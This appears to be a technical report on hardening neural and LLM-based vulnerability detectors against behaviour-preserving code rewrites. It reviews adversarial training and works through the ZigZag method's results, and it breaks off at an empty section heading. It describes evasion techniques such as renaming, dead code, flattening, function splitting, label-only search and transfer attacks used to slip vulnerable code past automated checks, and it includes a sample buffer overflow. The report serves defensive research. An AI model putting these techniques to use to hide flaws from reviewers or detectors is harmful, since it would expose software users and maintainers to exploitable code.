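# Robust Training of Neural Vulnerability Detectors Against Evasive Code Rewriting

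## How learned detectors find vulnerabilities and how rewriting hides them

A vulnerability detector reads source code and flags the parts that an attacker could exploit. For nearly a decade, researchers have built detectors by training neural networks on code known to be vulnerable or harmless, then using them to label new code. Large language models now do the same work, and software teams use them to check code automatically before it enters a product. An attacker can evade all these models by editing a vulnerable function so that the detector no longer flags it, even though the function runs as before and still contains the flaw. The usual countermeasure is robust training, in which developers add such edited functions to the training data. They either make these functions in advance or pick them during training because the current model handles them badly.

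### From a function to a score

NIST's glossary entry *Software Vulnerability*, from the US standards agency, defines the term as a flaw or weakness in code that an attacker could exploit. The definition used by CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, also requires that exploiting the weakness damage confidentiality, integrity or availability (NIST, *Vulnerabilities*, 2022).

A common case is the out-of-bounds write, in which a program writes data past the end, or before the beginning, of the memory meant for it. The program may crash. Worse, according to MITRE's *CWE-787*, an entry in a public list of weakness types, an attacker may overwrite control data such as a return address and so run code of their own. The out-of-bounds write stood fifth in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), down from second the year before. Here is one in C:

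```c
void read_tag(const char *input, int len)
{
    char tag[16];
    int i;

    for (i = 0; i < len; i++)
        tag[i] = input[i];
    store_tag(tag, len);
}
```

The array `tag` holds 16 characters, and nothing checks `len`. If a caller passes 17 or more, the loop writes beyond the array. Checking that `len` is at most 16 before the loop would fix it.

A neural network works on numbers, so a detector first has to turn code like this into vectors. *VulDeePecker* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first deep-learning system for the task. The program finds calls to library functions and, for each argument of a call, collects the statements connected with it, which are called a program slice. It combines the slices into "code gadgets" of a few related lines each and converts these to vectors. The network then processes each gadget both forwards and backwards, because statements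 before and after a call can both affect its arguments, and its last layers classify the gadget as vulnerable or not. The training and test data contained 61,638 gadgets, of which 17,725 were vulnerable.

The final step is much the same in other detectors. Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Making Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detectors Robust*, write Pr(D, q) for the probability that detector D assigns to program q being vulnerable. D flags q if that probability exceeds a threshold δ. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags a function that scores 0.9 and passes one that scores 0.4, so an attacker only needs to bring a vulnerable function's score down to 0.5 or below. The defender can make this harder by lowering the threshold, but that causes more false alarms.

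Detectors differ most in how they represent source code before passing it to the network. VulDeePecker and its successor SySeVR use sequences of tokens (names, operators, keywords) from program slices, and other early detectors use the tokens of a whole function. Devign builds a graph that, according to *Weakly Supervised Vulnerability Localization via Multiple Instance Learning* (2025), combines the token sequence with the syntax tree (how statements and expressions nest), the control flow (the order in which statements can run) and the data flow (which connects the place where a variable gets its value to the places that use it). A graph neural network then classifies the graph. Pretrained code transformers such as LineVul and CodeT5 come next in *AVIATOR*'s (2025) survey. They first learn from a large body of code, and developers then fine-tune them on labelled examples. The newest detectors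 are general-purpose language models that receive the function along with a written instruction. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) notes that such models can describe a flaw in words. When the developer wants only a yes or no, the probabilities of the two answers still work as a score.

It is unclear how much of the actual flaw these models detect. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025) compared language models with a simple classifier that used only code metrics, which measure properties such as code size and complexity. The best language model, a fine-tuned code transformer called UniXcoder, reached an F1 score of 20.69%, and the simple classifier reached 20.32%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable) and recall (the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags). Both did better than random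 guessing, which gives about 4%. But because the classifier did nearly as well using only metrics, the language model may also rely on surface features, which an attacker can change freely.

### What counts as a rewrite

Here is the same function after a loop change and a renaming:

```c
void read_tag(const char *src, int n)
{
    char buf[16];
    int k = 0;

    while (k < n) {
        buf[k] = src[k];
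        k++;
    }
    store_tag(buf, n);
}
```

A caller who passes 17 or more still overruns the array. But a token-based detector now receives a rather different sequence. For a graph-based detector, the syntax tree has changed because the loop is now a different kind of node, but the data flow from the input to the array is the same. Rath, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *NATGVD* that renaming alone may leave the control and data dependency graphs unchanged, so their attack on graph-based detectors restructures assignments, conditions and loops.

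A rewrite must preserve both the program's behavior and the vulnerability. In C, the first condition does not guarantee the second, because the language does not define what happens after an out-of-bounds write. Two programs can therefore behave the same on every ordinary input and differ on the inputs an attacker would use. For this reason, Li and colleagues treated the two conditions as separate requirements in their 2021 paper. They relied on an existing code-rewriting tool for the first. For the second, they marked the vulnerable lines, traced them into the rewritten programs and had experts examine a random 200 cases by hand, which took about 105 hours.

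Few experimenters can verify that every rewritten program behaves like the original. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (Sun, Oprea and Wong, 2026) checked 5,000 functions with a parser and a subset of 1,434 with a compiler, but explicitly does not claim formal equivalence at run time. The lack of such a guarantee hardly matters for an edit to a comment, but it can matter a good deal for more invasive edits. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen, 2025) tried to reuse published rewrites and found that many change behaviour.

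Hort and colleagues had collected 94 different rewrites from 28 publications. The ones that matter most for detectors fall into five kinds:

- Renaming gives variables, parameters or functions new names. It is the most common kind: 25 of the 28 publications rename variables. Some pick names at random, some use synonyms, and some search for the names that disturb the model most.
- Inert text is text that has no effect on the compiled program, such as comments, unused macros, and blocks that a preprocessor setting switches off.
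- Unreachable code sits behind a condition that is never true. Unlike a comment it is ordinary syntax, so a detector can only discount it by working out that the condition is false.
- Restructured control flow covers the exchange of `for` and `while` loops, the negation of a condition with its branches swapped, and the splitting of a compound condition into several simple ones.
- Function splitting moves parts of a function into new functions. Li, Tang and colleagues show a function with a known integer overflow, CVE-2012-0849, that their tool broke into two. A detector that takes one function at a time then gets the vulnerable code in pieces.

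Even simple edits that aren't tuned against a model can lower its performance. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) applied four such edits, all small changes to conditions, loops and comparisons, to every function in a test set, and most of the pretrained models performed worse. UniXcoder's performance held steady, which the paper attributes to its pretraining. This included a contrastive objective, which trains a model to give matching inputs similar internal representations. Consistent predictions can still be wrong, however, and UniXcoder's F1 score was about 21% in the comparison with code metrics.

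### The attacker

The attacker in these experiments submits code. Rath and colleagues describe an attack on GitHub, where anyone can propose a change to a public project through a pull request. The maintainers run automatic tools on the change, possibly including a learned detector, and decide whether to merge it. If they merge vulnerable code, the attacker can exploit it later. Sun and colleagues consider a build pipeline in which the detector passes or fails code with no human review afterward. Their attacker starts with a function that the detector already flags and edits it until it passes.

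How well an attacker can direct the search for an evasive rewrite depends on their access to the model. An attacker who has the weights can guide the search with gradients, which indicate how the score responds to each part of the input. Rath and colleagues assume an attacker with much less access, who submits a function and gets back only a label, not a probability. This attacker can only try rewrites and see which ones the detector labels as safe.

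An attacker who cannot access the target's weights can instead find a rewrite that works against a substitute model with public weights, then submit it to the target in the hope that it works there too. Sun and colleagues use this method against commercial models. They also use it when the target's weights are available but a direct search would take too much compute. For a model with 32 billion parameters, they estimate that a direct search takes about 20 hours on a single H100, a data-centre chip, for each type of edit.

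Some experimenters restrict the attacker further. Li, Tang and colleagues rule out obfuscated code because users may refuse it from a stranger. Rath and colleagues require code that an average developer might have written, and they exclude dead code because analysis tools can spot it. Sun and colleagues, however, allow dead code and odd-looking comments, and do not consider human reviewers or conventional analysis tools. Success rates from different papers therefore do not measure the same danger. For example, an attack that inserts strange text is a serious threat to a project that relies on automated checks, but less of a threat if somebody reads the patch.

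### Adversarial training and data augmentation

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training for image classifiers into the form that most later work uses. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, adapted it to programs:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{q\in Q^k} L(w,\, q(x),\, y)\Big]$$

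In this formula, x is a program and y is its correct label. Q^k is the set of all sequences of k rewrites from a fixed list, together with their parameters, such as the new name in a renaming. Applying a sequence q to the program gives q(x). L is the loss, which is large when the model with weights w does badly on the correct label. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the sequence in Q^k with the highest loss for a fixed model. The expectation averages this worst loss over programs from the distribution D. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of choosing the weights that make this average as low as possible.

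The label y does not change when x becomes q(x), which is correct only if the rewrite meets both conditions above. If a faulty rewrite removed the flaw, the unchanged label would train the model to flag harmless code.

The formula is attractive because it offers a guarantee. If the worst loss for a given program is low enough, no rewrite of that program in Q^k can evade the detector. The guarantee does not cover rewrites outside Q^k. For images, researchers usually allow any change that keeps each pixel within a small range of its original value, so that a person would not notice it. Ramakrishnan and colleagues observe that code has no equivalent of an imperceptible change. Q^k includes only the behaviour-preserving rewrites that the researchers chose to list, and an attacker can use others.

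Data augmentation is the cheaper alternative. For each training program x_i, the developer makes a rewritten copy x_i′ at random and trains on both:

$$\min_{w}\; \sum_i \big[\,L(w, x_i, y_i) + L(w, x_i', y_i)\,\big]$$

Training on randomly rewritten copies replaces the maximum over rewrites with a random draw. If only one of a function's 100 possible rewrites gets past the detector, a random copy has a 1% chance of being that rewrite, while a perfect search always finds it. The copies also stay fixed once training starts, but the worst rewrite changes as the weights change, so adversarial training has to search for it repeatedly.

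Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared the methods on models that predict a Java or Python method's name from its body, rather than on vulnerability detectors. The attacker could apply one of eight kinds of rewrite and used gradients to choose the inserted word. The F1 scores below are for a sequence model on two of their four datasets.

| Training | Java, no attack | Java, attacked | Python, no attack | Python, attacked |
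|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 37.8 | 23.3 | 28.9 | 16.2 |
| Data augmentation | 38.8 | 27.8 | 29.8 | 20.9 |
| Adversarial, words filled in at random | 40.0 | 27.5 | 36.6 | 29.8 |
| Adversarial, words chosen by gradient | 40.7 | 32.0 | 36.2 | 32.2 |

Full adversarial training did best under attack on both the Python and Java data, and it did not reduce performance on unaltered code. The source of this advantage is less clear. On the Python data, the version with random words already achieved most of the gain over augmentation, but on the Java data it achieved none, and the whole gain depended on the gradient. A second model, which represents a program by paths through its syntax tree, gained less. Augmentation changed its score under attack by between −1.2 and +0.7 points, and adversarial training raised it by 2.8 to 7.9 points. The researchers guess that this is because one rewrite alters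 many paths at once.

In the conference version of *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, Henkel, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) report that adversarial training beat augmentation in every evaluation. This is good evidence that searching for bad cases helps models of code, but weaker evidence about vulnerability detectors, because predicting a name depends heavily on the words in the code, while a vulnerability may depend on one missing comparison.

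### Why the search is only approximate

For images, the inner maximum is manageable. Each pixel's value can change only slightly, and the gradient gives the direction that raises the loss. The attacker repeatedly steps in that direction, returning to the allowed range whenever a step leaves it. Mądry and colleagues ran this procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images and ended at very similar losses, which suggests that much worse cases are at least hard to find this way.

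Code changes in discrete steps. A loop can be a `for` loop or a `while` loop, with nothing in between, and the same is true of variable names. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a function with three arguments has about 10^12 possible renamings of those arguments alone. Ramakrishnan and colleagues proved that the general search problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The image version is NP-complete, but gradient-based search works well enough on it in practice. Operations on a program's syntax tree have no gradient to follow.

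Their workaround splits the search into two stages. Before training, a tool applies each kind of rewrite to each program and leaves a hole wherever a new word belongs. During training, the method only has to fill the holes. It puts a placeholder in each hole, represented as a vector with one entry for every word in the vocabulary. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to those entries, takes a step in the direction that increases the loss, and picks the word whose entry is now largest. Yefet, Alon and Yahav had developed this use of gradients in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019). The chosen word is only an informed guess, because a gradient describes the effect of small changes and swapping one word for another is a large change. Bielik and Vechev add in *Adversarial Robustness for Code* (2020) that the approach suits renaming better than adding or removing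 whole statements, which is hard to optimise for.

Trying every longer sequence is still impractical, because eight kinds of rewrite in sequences of five make 32,768 combinations for each program. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained against single rewrites and then tested against a random sample of the five-step sequences. On one Java dataset, the normally trained sequence model's score fell from 32.3 to 9.8, while the adversarially trained model's fell from 37.8 to 29.7. Training against a weak attacker gave considerable protection against a stronger one, at least when both used the same eight kinds of rewrite.

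Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations*, optimised where to edit a program as well as which word to use there. The earlier method had chosen the place at random. In their method, one set of yes/no variables marks up to k places to change, and another selects the word for each place. To make gradients usable, they let every variable take any value between 0 and 1, optimised, and then drew definite choices using the resulting values as probabilities. Their attack succeeded about one and a half times as often as the one from Ramakrishnan and colleagues, again on predicting names. Training on the stronger attack also gave more robust models.

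Any rewrite that the search finds has a loss at or below the true maximum, so a low training loss does not guarantee that the model is robust. The search may have missed rewrites with a higher loss, and the training run alone is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

### How to count evasions

If a detector flags 80 of 100 vulnerable functions, its recall is 80% and its false-negative rate, the share of vulnerable functions it misses, is 20%. If an attacker then rewrites those 80 and the detector misses 60 of them, the attack success rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%. The detector now catches 20 of the original 100, so its recall has fallen to 20% and its false-negative rate has risen to 80%.

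The attack success rate is a poor guide on its own because it leaves out the 20 functions that the detector missed from the start, where there was nothing to evade. A detector that finds 4 vulnerabilities in 100 and loses 1 of them has an attack success rate of 25%. That sounds far better than 75%, but this detector ends up with only 3 detections, while the one with the 75% rate still has 20. The rate for one rewrite also doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities the detector would still find if an attacker could choose among several rewrites. For that, Sun and colleagues use complete resistance, the share of initially detected vulnerabilities that the detector still finds under every rewrite tested.

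Evaluation should also include the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless code that the detector flags. A detector that flagged everything would have perfect recall and no attacker could evade it, but it would be useless. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) introduced PrimeVul, a benchmark with roughly 32 harmless functions for each vulnerable one. At that ratio, the 100 vulnerable functions come with 3,200 harmless ones, and a false-positive rate of 10% means 320 false alarms alongside 80 correct detections. If robust training reduces missed vulnerabilities but increases false alarms, the detector may be flagging more code overall, whether or not it is vulnerable.

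## ZigZag, 2021: training two classifiers to disagree

ZigZag was the first robust training method made for vulnerability detectors. Li and colleagues introduced it in 2021, after they found that an off-the-shelf rewriting tool could make four existing detectors miss between 46% and 68% of the vulnerable code in a test set. ZigZag gives a detector two classifiers that share the same features. Training first makes the classifiers disagree on rewritten code that they get wrong, then adjusts the features until the two agree again. The resulting detectors missed far less vulnerable code than detectors trained with plain data augmentation, but an attacker who could choose among rewrites could still hide 12 of 19 real vulnerabilities from the best of them.

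### The programs, the detectors and the damage

Li and colleagues needed real vulnerabilities in programs that compile, and no existing dataset offered both in a suitable form. They therefore collected 6,803 C programs from two public US collections. The National Vulnerability Database records flaws in released software, and the Software Assurance Reference Dataset holds labelled test programs, some with both a flawed function and its patched version. The programs contain 6,865 vulnerable functions and 10,843 harmless ones. The researchers used a random 80% of the programs for training and the rest for testing.

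One of the four detectors, SySeVR, uses tokens from program slices. The other three classify whole functions. Two of these also use tokens, one with a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, and the other with a convolutional network, which detects short patterns anywhere in the sequence. The third uses paths through the syntax tree.

Li and colleagues rewrote the programs with Tigress, a tool that takes C source code and returns new C source code. They applied eight of its rewrites separately to every program. One replaces text strings with calls to functions that generate them, and another reorders a function's arguments or adds unused ones. A third flattens the control flow by cutting a function into blocks and adding a dispatcher that selects which block runs next (Altamura, Bragastini and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing the Effectiveness of the Tigress Obfuscator Against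 MOPSA and BinaryNinja*). Two more merge several functions into one, with or without flattening, and the remaining three split a function in different ways.

The experts checked 200 rewritten programs by hand, spending about half an hour on each, and found that all of them had kept their flaws. Rewriting could still remove the flaw from up to about 1.5% of programs, but that is too few to affect the results much.

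On the original test programs, the slice-based detector missed 9.9% of the vulnerable code and flagged 7.0% of the harmless code. On a test set that also included all the rewritten versions, it missed 68.1% and flagged 19.9%. The three function-level detectors missed 46% to 50% of the vulnerable code but flagged 38% to 42% of the harmless code. Li and colleagues suspect that rewriting affects slices more because they are only a few lines long, so an edit changes a larger part of the network's input.

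Both error rates rose, so a different threshold could not have restored the detectors' performance. For the five rewrites that merge or split functions, the published rates show that all four detectors did worse than random guessing, flagging a larger share of the harmless code than of the vulnerable code. On one of the splits, the convolutional detector flagged 59% of the harmless functions and 40% of the vulnerable ones.

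Newer detectors have the same weakness. *Are We Learning the Right Features?* (2025) reports that edits to features unrelated to a vulnerability lowered the recall of graph-based detectors by up to 29%.

### How the training works

ZigZag first makes rewritten copies of the training programs, as data augmentation does. In the main experiment, the defender used only three of the eight rewrites: the change to the arguments and two of the splits. Li and colleagues kept the other five for testing.

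An ordinary neural detector has two parts. The first layers, the feature generator F, turn the code into learned features. The last layers, the classifier, turn those features into a probability that the code is vulnerable. ZigZag keeps one feature generator and attaches two classifiers to it, which have the same design but start from different random weights. The two classifiers assign an example x the probabilities c₁(x, F) and c₂(x, F) of being vulnerable.

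In the first stage, F and both classifiers train together on the original programs, X, and ignore the rewritten copies. They minimise the usual classification loss, called cross-entropy, added up over the two classifiers:

$$L_c(X) = -\sum_{l=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X}\big[\,y\log c_l(x,F) + (1-y)\log(1-c_l(x,F))\,\big]$$

Here y is 1 for vulnerable code and 0 for harmless code. The loss is high for confident mistakes. If a function is vulnerable, predicting a 0.9 probability that it is vulnerable gives a loss of about 0.1, while predicting 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. After this stage, both classifiers label nearly all of the original programs correctly but still mislabel many of the rewritten copies.

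The second stage holds F fixed and trains only the classifiers. The program first runs both of them on the rewritten copies, X′, and collects the "hard examples", X″, which are the copies that at least one classifier labels wrongly. It then trains the classifiers to disagree on them as much as possible while still labelling the original programs correctly:

$$\min_{C_1,C_2}\;\Big[L_c(X) - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X''}\big|c_1(x,F)-c_2(x,F)\big|\Big]$$

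Because of the minus sign, training favors disagreement between the two classifiers. Suppose a rewritten vulnerable function scores 0.30 with one classifier and 0.25 with the other. Li and colleagues set the threshold for the slice-based detector at 0.4, so both classifiers miss the function. Training might widen the 0.05 gap between the scores by moving them to 0.70 and 0.10.

The third stage does the reverse. It holds the classifiers fixed and trains the feature generator to make them agree on all the rewritten copies:

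$$\min_{F}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X'}\big|c_1(x,F)-c_2(x,F)\big|$$

To close the gap, F has to represent the rewritten function so that two rather different classifiers produce similar outputs for it. The second and third stages then alternate, which gives the method its name. Li and colleagues ran them eight times for the slice-based detector.

ZigZag does much less searching than the adversarial training of Ramakrishnan and colleagues. Its pool of rewritten copies stays fixed during training, and only the selection of hard examples changes as the classifiers change. Li and colleagues call their augmented baseline "conventional adversarial training", but this report counts it as data augmentation because it also uses copies made in advance.

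Data augmentation directly trains the detector to give each copy its correct label, but ZigZag uses those labels only to decide which copies count as hard. A faulty rewrite that removes the flaw but keeps the label "vulnerable" should therefore do less harm in ZigZag. However, the third stage rewards agreement on a wrong answer as much as agreement on the right one. If both classifiers score a rewritten vulnerable function at 0.1, the third-stage loss is zero. Only the second stage can undo this agreement, by selecting the function as a hard example and training the classifiers to disagree on it.

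### Why disagreement is useful

Li and colleagues start from the idea that successful evasions tend to lie close to a classifier's decision boundary, the line between the features it labels vulnerable and those it labels harmless. Near that line, a small change in the features is enough to change the label. Any single boundary will have some examples nearby. With two classifiers, an attacker has to get a program past both, and if their boundaries are far apart, a program close to one is probably not close to the other.

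Li and colleagues do not explain how the finished detector combines the two scores, which determines whether an attacker has to fool both classifiers. If the detector flags a program whenever either classifier does, the attacker must fool both. If it averages the scores, one very low score can outweigh the other. For example, with a threshold of 0.4, scores of 0.6 and 0.1 average 0.35, so the program passes even though one classifier flagged it.

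The learned features may matter more than the second classifier. By the end of training, the two classifiers should agree on most rewritten copies, so using both at test time adds little for such programs. The feature generator, however, has learned to represent a program and its rewritten copies similarly.

An earlier method for images supports this reading. In *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Saito, Watanabe and colleagues (2017) used the same three stages and measure of disagreement as ZigZag. They wanted a classifier trained on labelled images from one source to work on unlabelled images from another, such as photographs from a different camera, and were not considering an attacker. They found that the stage that pushes the classifiers apart is necessary because two classifiers trained on the same data can end up nearly identical, and comparing identical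 classifiers doesn't show where both are unreliable.

Saito and colleagues based their method on a theorem by Ben-David and others, which bounds the error rate of a classifier h on new data:

$$R_T(h) \;\le\; R_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

In ZigZag, S stands for the original programs and T for the rewritten ones. R_S and R_T are the error rates on each, and λ is the error that even the best single classifier for both would make. The term d(S, T) measures how much two classifiers' rate of disagreement can differ between the original and rewritten programs. If all the classifiers under consideration agree on the original programs, half of d is the largest share of rewritten programs on which any two of them can disagree. The second stage approximates that largest disagreement, and the third stage reduces it.

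The bound gives the method some theoretical support, but it offers no protection against a determined attacker. R_T is an average over programs drawn from T, which here means programs that went through the defender's three rewrites. An attacker can choose the program in T that is least favourable to the detector, or use a rewrite outside T.

Li and colleagues left open whether three or more classifiers would work better. In *Multiple Classifiers Based Adversarial Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021), Yang, Kim and Wang found that three classifiers usually gave the best balance of accuracy and efficiency for images.

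### What ZigZag adds to augmentation

Li and colleagues trained each detector in three ways and tested it on the original and rewritten programs together. These are the results for the slice-based detector. The augmentation rates are approximate because they come from the differences Li and colleagues report.

| Training | False-negative rate | False-positive rate | F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
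| Original programs only | 68.1% | 19.9% | 35.7% | 2.5 hours |
| Data augmentation | about 32% | about 16% | 69.8% | 4.7 hours |
| ZigZag | 19.2% | 8.4% | 81.7% | 11.5 hours |

Augmentation accounts for about 36 of the 49 points by which the false-negative rate fell, so most of that improvement came from training the detector on any rewritten code at all. ZigZag reduced the false-alarm rate more than augmentation did, lowering it by 7 points on top of augmentation's 4 or so. This makes it unlikely that ZigZag caught more vulnerabilities just by flagging more code.

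It is harder to tell which part of ZigZag produced the extra points, because Li and colleagues compared the complete method with augmentation and did not test its parts separately. Training an augmented detector for the same 11.5 hours, with two classifiers that were not pushed to disagree, would have shown how much the disagreement contributes.

Almost all of ZigZag's extra computing time is in training, which took about two and a half times as long as with augmentation on a computer with two graphics cards. Checking one example took 0.032 seconds instead of 0.029. The extra time matters little for a detector that a company trains once and runs many times.

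The hardened detectors still worked on ordinary code. On the original test programs, the slice-based detector missed 10.9% of the vulnerable code, up from 9.9%, but flagged only 2.2% of the harmless code, down from 7.0%. The recurrent function-level detector's false-negative rate rose more, from 12.0% to 16.5%. On the full test set, the three function-level detectors with ZigZag missed between 21% and 30% of the vulnerable code and flagged between 17% and 21% of the harmless code.

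These false-positive rates would be a problem in practice. If the hardened slice-based detector kept the same error rates at PrimeVul's ratio of harmless to vulnerable functions, it would raise about 3.3 false alarms for every vulnerability it caught. Its F1 score of 81.7% doesn't reflect this because it was measured on a dataset with fewer than two harmless functions for each vulnerable one.

### Rewrites held out of training

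The defender cannot know which rewrite an attacker will use, so the five rewrites left out of training are the more interesting part of the test. The table gives the slice-based detector's false-negative rate for each rewrite.

| Rewrite | In ZigZag's training | Original detector | ZigZag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 9.9% | 10.9% |
| Arguments reordered or added | yes | 67.9% | 15.7% |
| Block split into functions | yes | 76.8% | 19.6% |
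| Block split, then the new calls split | yes | 77.8% | 19.5% |
| Strings generated by function calls | no | 66.4% | 19.1% |
| Control flow flattened | no | 75.4% | 21.2% |
| Functions merged | no | 77.7% | 21.7% |
| Functions merged and flattened | no | 78.6% | 21.6% |
| Top-level statements split into functions | no | 77.5% | 21.7% |

ZigZag's miss rate averaged only 2.8 points higher under the held-out rewrites than under the ones it had trained on. The choice of training rewrites made little difference. Li and colleagues tried four different sets of three to six rewrites, and the resulting detectors' miss rates averaged only 0.9 points higher than that of a detector trained on all eight.

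This result may overstate how well training on a few rewrites protects a detector against others, because the held-out rewrites were probably not very new to it. One of them splits functions, as do two of the rewrites used in training. Another combines merging and flattening, each of which also appears separately in training.

More importantly, all eight rewrites came from one tool, Tigress, which also makes changes that nobody requested. In one printed example, Li and colleagues asked it only to split a function, but the output also has a `while` loop instead of a `for` loop, pointers instead of arrays, and plain numbers instead of named constants. Tigress works on a simplified form of C in which, for instance, every loop has the same basic shape, so similar side effects probably occur in all eight rewrites. If so, a detector trained on any three of them has already been trained on those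 side effects. Some of the original damage may also come from the side effects and not from the splitting or merging. Li and colleagues could have separated the two by running programs through Tigress without any rewrite and testing the detectors on the output.

The convolutional detector's results fit this explanation. With ZigZag, it missed about 33% of vulnerable samples under the three rewrites used in training and about 31% under the five held-out rewrites, so the supposedly unfamiliar code was slightly easier. A stricter test would hold out rewrites from a different source, as a 2024 experiment did.

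Tigress's rewrites may also be unrealistic. Li and colleagues excluded obfuscated code, which is deliberately made hard to understand, and state that none of their eight rewrites involves obfuscation. But Tigress's developers describe it as an obfuscator, and Altamura and colleagues call flattening a well-known obfuscation. A human reviewer would probably notice a function that Tigress had flattened. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their edits are large and leave open whether ZigZag would be robust to small ones.

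### Rule-based scanners on the same code

Many software teams use scanners that apply rules written by experts or search for copies of known vulnerable code. Li and colleagues ran three such scanners on the same mix of original and rewritten programs.

VUDDY, which looks for functions nearly identical to known vulnerable ones, missed 93.2% of the vulnerable code because almost any rewrite destroys the match. It flagged only 1.9% of the harmless code. Flawfinder, an open-source scanner that applies rules without tracing how data moves through a program, missed 77.1% of the vulnerable code and flagged 62.8% of the harmless code. Checkmarx, a commercial scanner that does trace data, missed 58.5% and flagged 38.6%.

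With ZigZag, the slice-based detector missed 19.2% of vulnerabilities, fewer than any of the three, and only VUDDY raised fewer false alarms. Without ZigZag, it missed 68.1%, more than Checkmarx, though it raised about half as many false alarms as Checkmarx did. Replacing Checkmarx with the unprotected detector would therefore have made it easier to evade detection with these rewrites.

The comparison does not establish that scanners are more fragile than neural detectors. Li and colleagues give the scanners' results only for the mixed test set, so we cannot work out how many vulnerabilities the scanners would have missed anyway. The neural detectors also had an advantage over the two rule-based scanners because they were trained on programs from the same two collections as the test programs.

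### An average can hide the worst case

The last test used vulnerabilities in three widely used open-source products, the video software FFmpeg, the network analyser Wireshark and the encryption library OpenSSL. These vulnerabilities became public between 2017 and 2019, after the ones in the training data. Li and colleagues found 19 that the original slice-based detector caught in the unaltered code but missed after at least one rewrite. Most of the 19 had several such rewrites, for a total of 73 missed versions. The researchers then ran the ZigZag detector on these versions.

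Li and colleagues report that the detector found all 19 vulnerabilities, counting a vulnerability as detected if the detector caught at least one of its rewritten versions. It caught 54 of the 73 versions, or 74%. But an attacker needs only one version that goes undetected, and 12 of the 19 vulnerabilities had one. The detector caught every listed version of only the other seven, or 37% of the vulnerabilities. Li and colleagues mention the 12 and concede that there is much room for improvement.

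The same count for the other three detectors is worse:

| Detector with ZigZag | Rewritten versions that had evaded the original detector | Still missed | Vulnerabilities concerned | Can still be hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slices, tokens | 73 | 19 | 19 | 12 |
| Functions, tokens, convolutional | 18 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Functions, tokens, recurrent | 28 | 12 | 10 | 9 |
| Functions, syntax tree | 38 | 14 | 12 | 11 |

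The syntax-tree detector caught 24 of 38 rewritten versions, but 11 of its 12 vulnerabilities could still get past it.

The gap between familiar and unfamiliar rewrites is also wider on these real programs. The slice-based detector missed 3 of the 20 versions (15%) made with the rewrites it was trained on, and 16 of the 53 (30%) made with the others. These samples are small, but they are a reason to doubt that the 2.8-point gap in the main test would hold for real software.

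Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, uses an example with two inputs and two attacks to show why an average misleads here. The first attack works only on the first input and the second only on the second, so each has a success rate of 50%. An attacker who can try both succeeds on both inputs, so the true rate is 100%. With more inputs and attacks, each attack's success rate can be close to zero while an attacker who tries them all still succeeds on every input.

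For a detector, let m(x, a) be 1 if it misses vulnerability x after rewrite a, and 0 if it catches it. With n vulnerabilities and k rewrites, three summaries of the same results always stand in this order:

$$\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{x}\sum_{a} m(x,a)\;\le\;\max_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_x m(x,a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \max_a m(x,a)$$

The left side is the average over all rewrites. The middle is the rate for the single most damaging rewrite, which applies to an attacker who has to use the same rewrite everywhere. The right side is the worst case, in which the attacker picks the most damaging rewrite for each vulnerability.

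With ZigZag, the slice-based detector misses an average of 20.0% of vulnerable functions across the eight rewrites, and 21.7% under the most damaging one. These figures don't determine the worst case, which is the share of functions missed under at least one rewrite. That share would be close to 21.7% if the same functions were missed every time, and about 83% if each rewrite caused misses independently. The truth probably lies in between, because some functions are hard to recognise in any form.

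The 12 in 19 is also an imperfect estimate of the worst case. The published list leaves out any vulnerability that no rewrite had hidden from the original detector, so the 19 are the difficult cases, and the result looks worse than it would for all vulnerabilities. But the list also leaves out the rewritten versions that the original detector caught. ZigZag changed the detector, so some of those versions may now evade it, which would make the result look better than it should.

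The standard remedy is an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one built after the defence is complete, by an attacker who knows how it works. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also advises against testing only with the attacks used in training, and adds that several nearly identical attacks are little more useful than one. ZigZag's evaluation nominally meets the checklist's first point with its five held-out rewrites, but does poorly on the second because all five come from Tigress.

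ZigZag's evaluation includes no adaptive attack. Tigress rewrote the programs without any information about the detectors, and the 73 difficult versions were difficult for the original detector, not the hardened one. Each program also received only one rewrite at a time, although Tigress can apply several in sequence and can produce many versions of the same program from different random seeds. An attacker with access to the hardened detector could test such versions until one evaded detection, so 12 is the minimum number of vulnerabilities in this group of 19 that remain easy to hide.

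## The 2024 test of whether robustness carries over to new rewrites

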